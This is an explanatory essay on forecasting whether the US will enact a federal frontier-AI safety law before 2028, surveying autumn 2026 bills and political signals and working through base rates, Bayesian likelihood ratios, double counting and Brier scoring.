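Campaigners who care about catastrophe also need the effort to lead to policies that address catastrophic risks. The hope in the paper is that anger about, say, chatbots and teenage suicide will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which governments can then apply to those risks. But the process could stall at shallow measures such as parental controls, as the paper acknowledges. The data center votes have so far stalled in a similar way. A 25-megawatt cap doesn't give anyone the power to inspect a model, and WVXU reports that Ohio projects already permitted or under construction will largely go ahead.

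The paper goes further and argues that policymakers will not act against powerful interests unless the public mobilizes over everyday harms. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois count against that claim, because all three passed while voters ranked AI low among their concerns and without a mass movement demanding them. But leading AI companies had come to accept at least two of these laws, so the claim may still hold for rules the companies would fight, such as the ban on releasing unsafe models that New York dropped from its bill.

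## Forecasting policy from a poll, with autumn 2026 as the example

The question in this example is whether a US federal statute imposing safety duties on frontier AI developers will be enacted before 1 January 2028. A safety duty means testing models, submitting to outside audits, reporting incidents, keeping a working off switch, or obeying limits on what a company may train or release. A law passed over the president's veto counts, but executive orders, export controls on chips, data center rules and whistleblower protections do not. State bills such as California's SB 813 and AB 1405 don't count either, though more state laws might make companies more willing to accept one national standard.

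A forecaster should settle these details before looking at the news. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation*, a question about 2025, is a good model. Under its rules, only a statute with binding requirements counted, not executive orders, research funding or study committees.

### Government action from September to early December

Nearly everything Congress did about frontier AI that autumn was agenda activity.

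| Bill | What it would do | Latest status | Would it meet the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new department has written safety rules | In committee in both chambers | Yes |
| Kennedy's shutdown bill | Make developers build in a way to shut their systems down | Planned for 16 September, with no date for a vote | Yes |
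| Hawley's bipartisan bill | Cover national security, civil liberties and labor protections | Introduced, with no date for a vote | Depends on the final text |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley, Murphy) | Make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking | Not enacted | No, it only allows lawsuits |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Require risk plans, audits and incident reports | In a House committee, under revision | Yes |
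| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Require an off switch and let the government order its use | In a House committee | Yes |

The Sanders–Casar bill is the strictest. According to The Standard, it would stop companies from training or modifying any system built with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until the new department was fully staffed and had written its rules, and some reckless violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would need the department's approval to release a system to the public. Even the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but called for a more measured approach.

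John Kennedy and Josh Hawley are Republicans, so their bills show that interest in regulation crossed party lines. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* that senators of both parties still expected nothing to pass soon. Mark Warner, a Democrat, explained, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

The FRONTIER Act looked like the most likely route to the target, but its timetable kept slipping. In August, one of its Democratic supporters wanted a committee to vote on it in September and, after the Hugging Face hack, to add language on containing AI models (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, Jay Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December, Saxena reported. The number of cosponsors still rose, from five original cosponsors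 in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) to eleven in Crowell & Moring's November briefing.

On 19 November Lori Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would override only weaker state laws. The original would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. A week later she had not released the revised text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without him. The revision may please Democrats who disliked the original, but a uniform national rule was much of the bill's appeal to Republicans and companies, and the bill will need some Republican votes in the Senate.

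Ted Lieu wanted Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before the new members arrived. He and Nathaniel Moran had introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. But the bill might not cover the breach that helped launch it, because it applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing, and the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model.

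In November, House members from both parties also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. It plans to help write bills and advise Congress when AI systems malfunction. According to Lau and colleagues, incoming committee leaders who wanted to protect their own jurisdictions resisted a proposal for a select committee on AI.

The White House accord was the main event at the level of voluntary commitments. It relies mostly on internal and external auditors, and AP described it as allowing for later regulation. Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington the same month, and Sanders urged Trump to negotiate limits on AI with him. A US–China dialogue also belongs at this level, because an agreement to talk doesn't require developers to do anything.

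The government did take binding action, though not on AI safety. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through overseas data centers, and a week later it put seven Southeast Asian companies on a trade blacklist. The Senate also voted 73 to 25 to advance BAAJA, a bill on construction permits that would direct regulators to protect electricity customers from data center costs. By 2 December Hanania was discussing the bill's "recent passage" in *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*.

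President Trump opposed binding safety rules in most of his statements. He told the United Nations in September that he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he encouraged companies to police themselves. His Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring companies to get a license before releasing a model. In March, the White House asked Congress to act on children's safety, electricity costs, copyright, censorship and education, but the list included no duties for frontier developers.

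The White House had also helped defeat a Utah Republican's bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports. In a February letter, it called the bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House may have objected partly to states making AI rules at all. Trump could therefore still accept similar requirements in a federal law that overrode state laws, though Trahan's revision makes that deal harder to reach.

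### Choosing a base rate

A forecaster can start from the adoption rate for popular proposals, roughly 45% over four years at 80% support. In early December 2026 about 13 months remained before the deadline. If a law is equally likely to pass in any month, the chance is

1 − 0.55^(13/48) ≈ 0.15, or 15%.

Congress's record on AI leads to a similar estimate. It enacted no qualifying law from 2023 to early December 2026. Laplace's rule of succession, a common way to estimate the chance of an event with a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. With no laws in four years, the chance of one in the following year is (0 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 17%.

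Passage records for individual bills are harder to use. By 3 August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows a selection of AI bills, listed one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. That Act prohibits people from publishing intimate images without the subject's consent and puts no safety duties on frontier developers. The target can be more likely to be met than any single bill is to pass, because any one of many bills could meet it. If 20 bills each had an independent 2% chance, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. But the bills depend on the same committees, Senate and president. If a single negotiation decides whether they all pass or all fail, the chance is much closer to 2%.

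The adoption rate is the better starting point. The 15% figure is already for measures with strong public support, so another poll showing 80% support for safety rules adds no information. A poll can change the forecast only if it shows something the adoption rate doesn't account for, such as a sudden rise in fear.

### Updating on a surge in the polls

Bayes' rule says how far new evidence should move a forecast:

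posterior odds = prior odds × P(poll surge | law follows) / P(poll surge | no law follows).

The odds are the chance that a law passes divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 15% prior means odds of 15/85, or 0.176. If the ratio on the right is 1.5, the odds rise to 0.265, and the probability is 0.265/1.265, or 21%.

This table illustrates the ratio with hypothetical numbers. Of 100 popular proposals, 15 become law within 13 months and 85 do not. A surge in the polls comes before 9 of the 15 successes. How much a surge raises the chance of success depends on how many of the 85 failures also had one.

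| Failures that had a surge | Ratio | Chance of a law after a surge |
|---|---|---|
| 51 of 85 (60%) | 1 | 9/60 = 15% |
| 34 of 85 (40%) | 1.5 | 9/43 = 21% |
| 17 of 85 (20%) | 3 | 9/26 = 35% |

In the first row, public alarm came before most of the laws, but it doesn't help the forecaster because it was just as common before the failures. The ratio therefore stays near 1 if surges of alarm often pass without a new law. People can also easily overestimate the ratio from memory, because they remember the fear of nuclear war that preceded the 1987 treaty and forget the fear of 1998, which no treaty followed.

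Page and Shapiro's study gives a rough idea of a realistic ratio. They found an improvement from about 32% to 43%, which raises the odds from 0.47 to 0.75, a ratio of 1.6. A change in fear should raise the odds less than the changes in policy preferences they studied. Nobody has produced evidence that would justify a ratio of 3 for a poll on extinction.

The forecaster has to check that a surge happened before using any of these ratios. The Reuters/Ipsos figure for voters was about 62% in both August 2025 and October 2026.

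### Congress and the veto

The midterm results are separate evidence and need their own ratio. So does the president's opposition. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the new Democratic majorities double the odds of a qualifying law, and that the president's stance multiplies them by 0.4. Without any poll, the odds are

0.176 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.141,

which is a probability of 12%. With a poll surge worth 1.5, the probability is 17%. Both ratios are judgments, and changing either of them from cautious to bold would move the forecast at least as much as the poll does.

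She can check the 12% by estimating the chance of each step a bill must get through. A 30% chance that Congress passes a qualifying measure, and a 40% chance that the measure then gets past the president, would give 12%. The 40% may look high, because Democrats would need the votes of about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override a veto.

In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks that an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate but that strong rules don't yet have a veto-proof majority. His pessimism about the veto is somewhat more credible because he wants much stricter regulation. He also describes ways around a veto. Large majorities might support modest measures, possibly including compulsory incident reports and kill switches, and Congress could attach AI rules to the annual defense bill or a bill that funds the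 government, which a president finds hard to veto. Congressional leaders of both parties were already backing an attempt to add chip export limits to the defense bill.

The forecast depends heavily on what counts as a safety duty, because weaker measures are more likely to be adopted. A law that only required companies to report accidents would count here. If only a pause or a licensing system counted, the probability should be far below 12%.

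### One surge counted twice

In September 2026 a forecaster might have noticed two signs that policy would change, a surge of news about extinction and an alarming poll. If she gave each a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio of 2.25 would raise a 15% prior to 28%. But if the poll rose only because of the news, it adds no information, and she should apply the ratio of 1.5 only once, which gives 21%.

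The ratio for the poll should therefore take the news as already known:

P(poll surge | law follows, news surge) / P(poll surge | no law follows, news surge).

Suppose that after heavy coverage, fear rises in the polls in 50% of the cases in which a law follows and in 40% of the cases in which none does. A rise then multiplies the odds of a law by 50/40, or 1.25, and together with the news it brings the forecast to 25%. If fear stays flat, the odds are multiplied by 50/60, or 0.83, and the forecast falls back to 18%. On these numbers, a poll that shows high but unchanged fear after weeks of alarming news is a small reason to think Congress is less likely to pass a law.

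Other signs can repeat the poll's information. Wiblin says the Hugging Face hacks and Jacob Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress. The same events filled the news and gave bill sponsors something to cite. A forecaster who applies a separate likelihood ratio for the hacks, the headlines, the poll and the new bills could reach 50% on what is largely one piece of evidence.

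The election can also overlap with the polls, because if fear of AI helped Democrats win, the ratio for the new majorities already includes some of that fear's effect.

### Published forecasts

Published forecasts of AI legislation for 2026 mostly ranged from 13% to 26%, but they covered different events. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* stood at 21% in late July 2026, with 820 forecasters. An executive order alone would have been enough for a yes. On the play-money site Manifold, a copy of the question fell from 37% in January, when there was little trading, to 26% in May. The rules in Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* require a new duty that applies because of a model's general abilities, so laws on particular uses, such as deepfakes, don't count.

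Real-money markets had looser definitions. In early June, one on Kalshi gave a 17% chance that a bill regulating AI would become law by the end of the year, according to ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*. Traders had exchanged only about $7,100 on it, so one person could have moved the price. Under the Polymarket rules quoted in Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, a law that stopped companies from using AI to talk to customers would count as an AI safety bill.

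The closest match to the target in content is an item in Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law*. In October 2025, traders gave a 13% chance of federal restrictions on models above a certain size by 3 January 2027, and a 43% chance of restrictions on deepfakes of real people. They evidently expected Congress to deal with familiar harms first.

A longer deadline should raise the probability. If Kalshi's 17% over seven months reflected a constant monthly chance, it would become about 29% over 13 months. But the target here is narrower than Kalshi's, which makes it less likely. The calculated range of 12% to 21% is therefore roughly in line with the markets, though the comparison is too loose to confirm it.

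All these prices date from before September, so they can't show how much the surge changed forecasters' minds. Comparing one market's prices in late August and early October would. Past results are a reason for caution about predicting a new law. RAND's forecasters gave a final estimate of 1% for a binding federal AI law before 2026, and none passed. Polymarket's question for 2025 also resolved "no", according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*.

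Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasting tools now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. He lists conditional questions, about how one event would change the chance of another, among the remaining challenges. How much a poll result should change a policy forecast is a question of this kind. A reader could ask one of these tools for the chance of a safety law, then ask again assuming that catastrophe belief has risen by ten points. The difference between the two answers would be interesting but not yet reliable.

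### Scoring the forecasts

Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

The base rate put the chance of a federal AI safety law passing within eleven weeks of the September poll at about 3%. Updating on the poll with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raised the forecast to 4.4%. No law passed, so the Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.0009 without the poll and 0.0019 with it. The forecast that ignored the poll was trivially better, but almost any low forecast would have scored well.

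For the longer target, the two forecasts are 12% and 17%. They will score about 0.014 and 0.029 if no law passes by 2028, and about 0.77 and 0.69 if one does. One result can't show which method is better, so the forecaster would have to repeat the exercise for many polls and policies.

### Errors that exaggerate what polls predict

A difference in question wording can look like a surge in polls. YouGov's 53% and Politico's 63% came from different questions. If a forecaster treated the gap as a surge and multiplied the odds of a policy change by 1.5, a 15% forecast would rise to 21%.

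Almost any poll seems to predict policy if the writer chooses the outcome afterwards. By December a writer could have pointed to the accord, the new caucus, the chip rule or BAAJA as the response to public fear. If six such outcomes each have an independent 15% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.85⁶, or 62%. A writer who then picks one that happened will seem to have predicted a 15% event, even though there was a 62% chance of having at least one to pick.

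The most tempting mistake is to count bills as laws, because there are so many bills. By the summer of 2026, for example, members of Congress had introduced more than twenty measures to regulate prediction markets, according to Moynihan's *The Only Thing Congress Has Banned Is Itself, Kinda*. Only one had taken effect, a resolution that stops senators and their staff from trading. Any AI bill that has not passed when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027 expires, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
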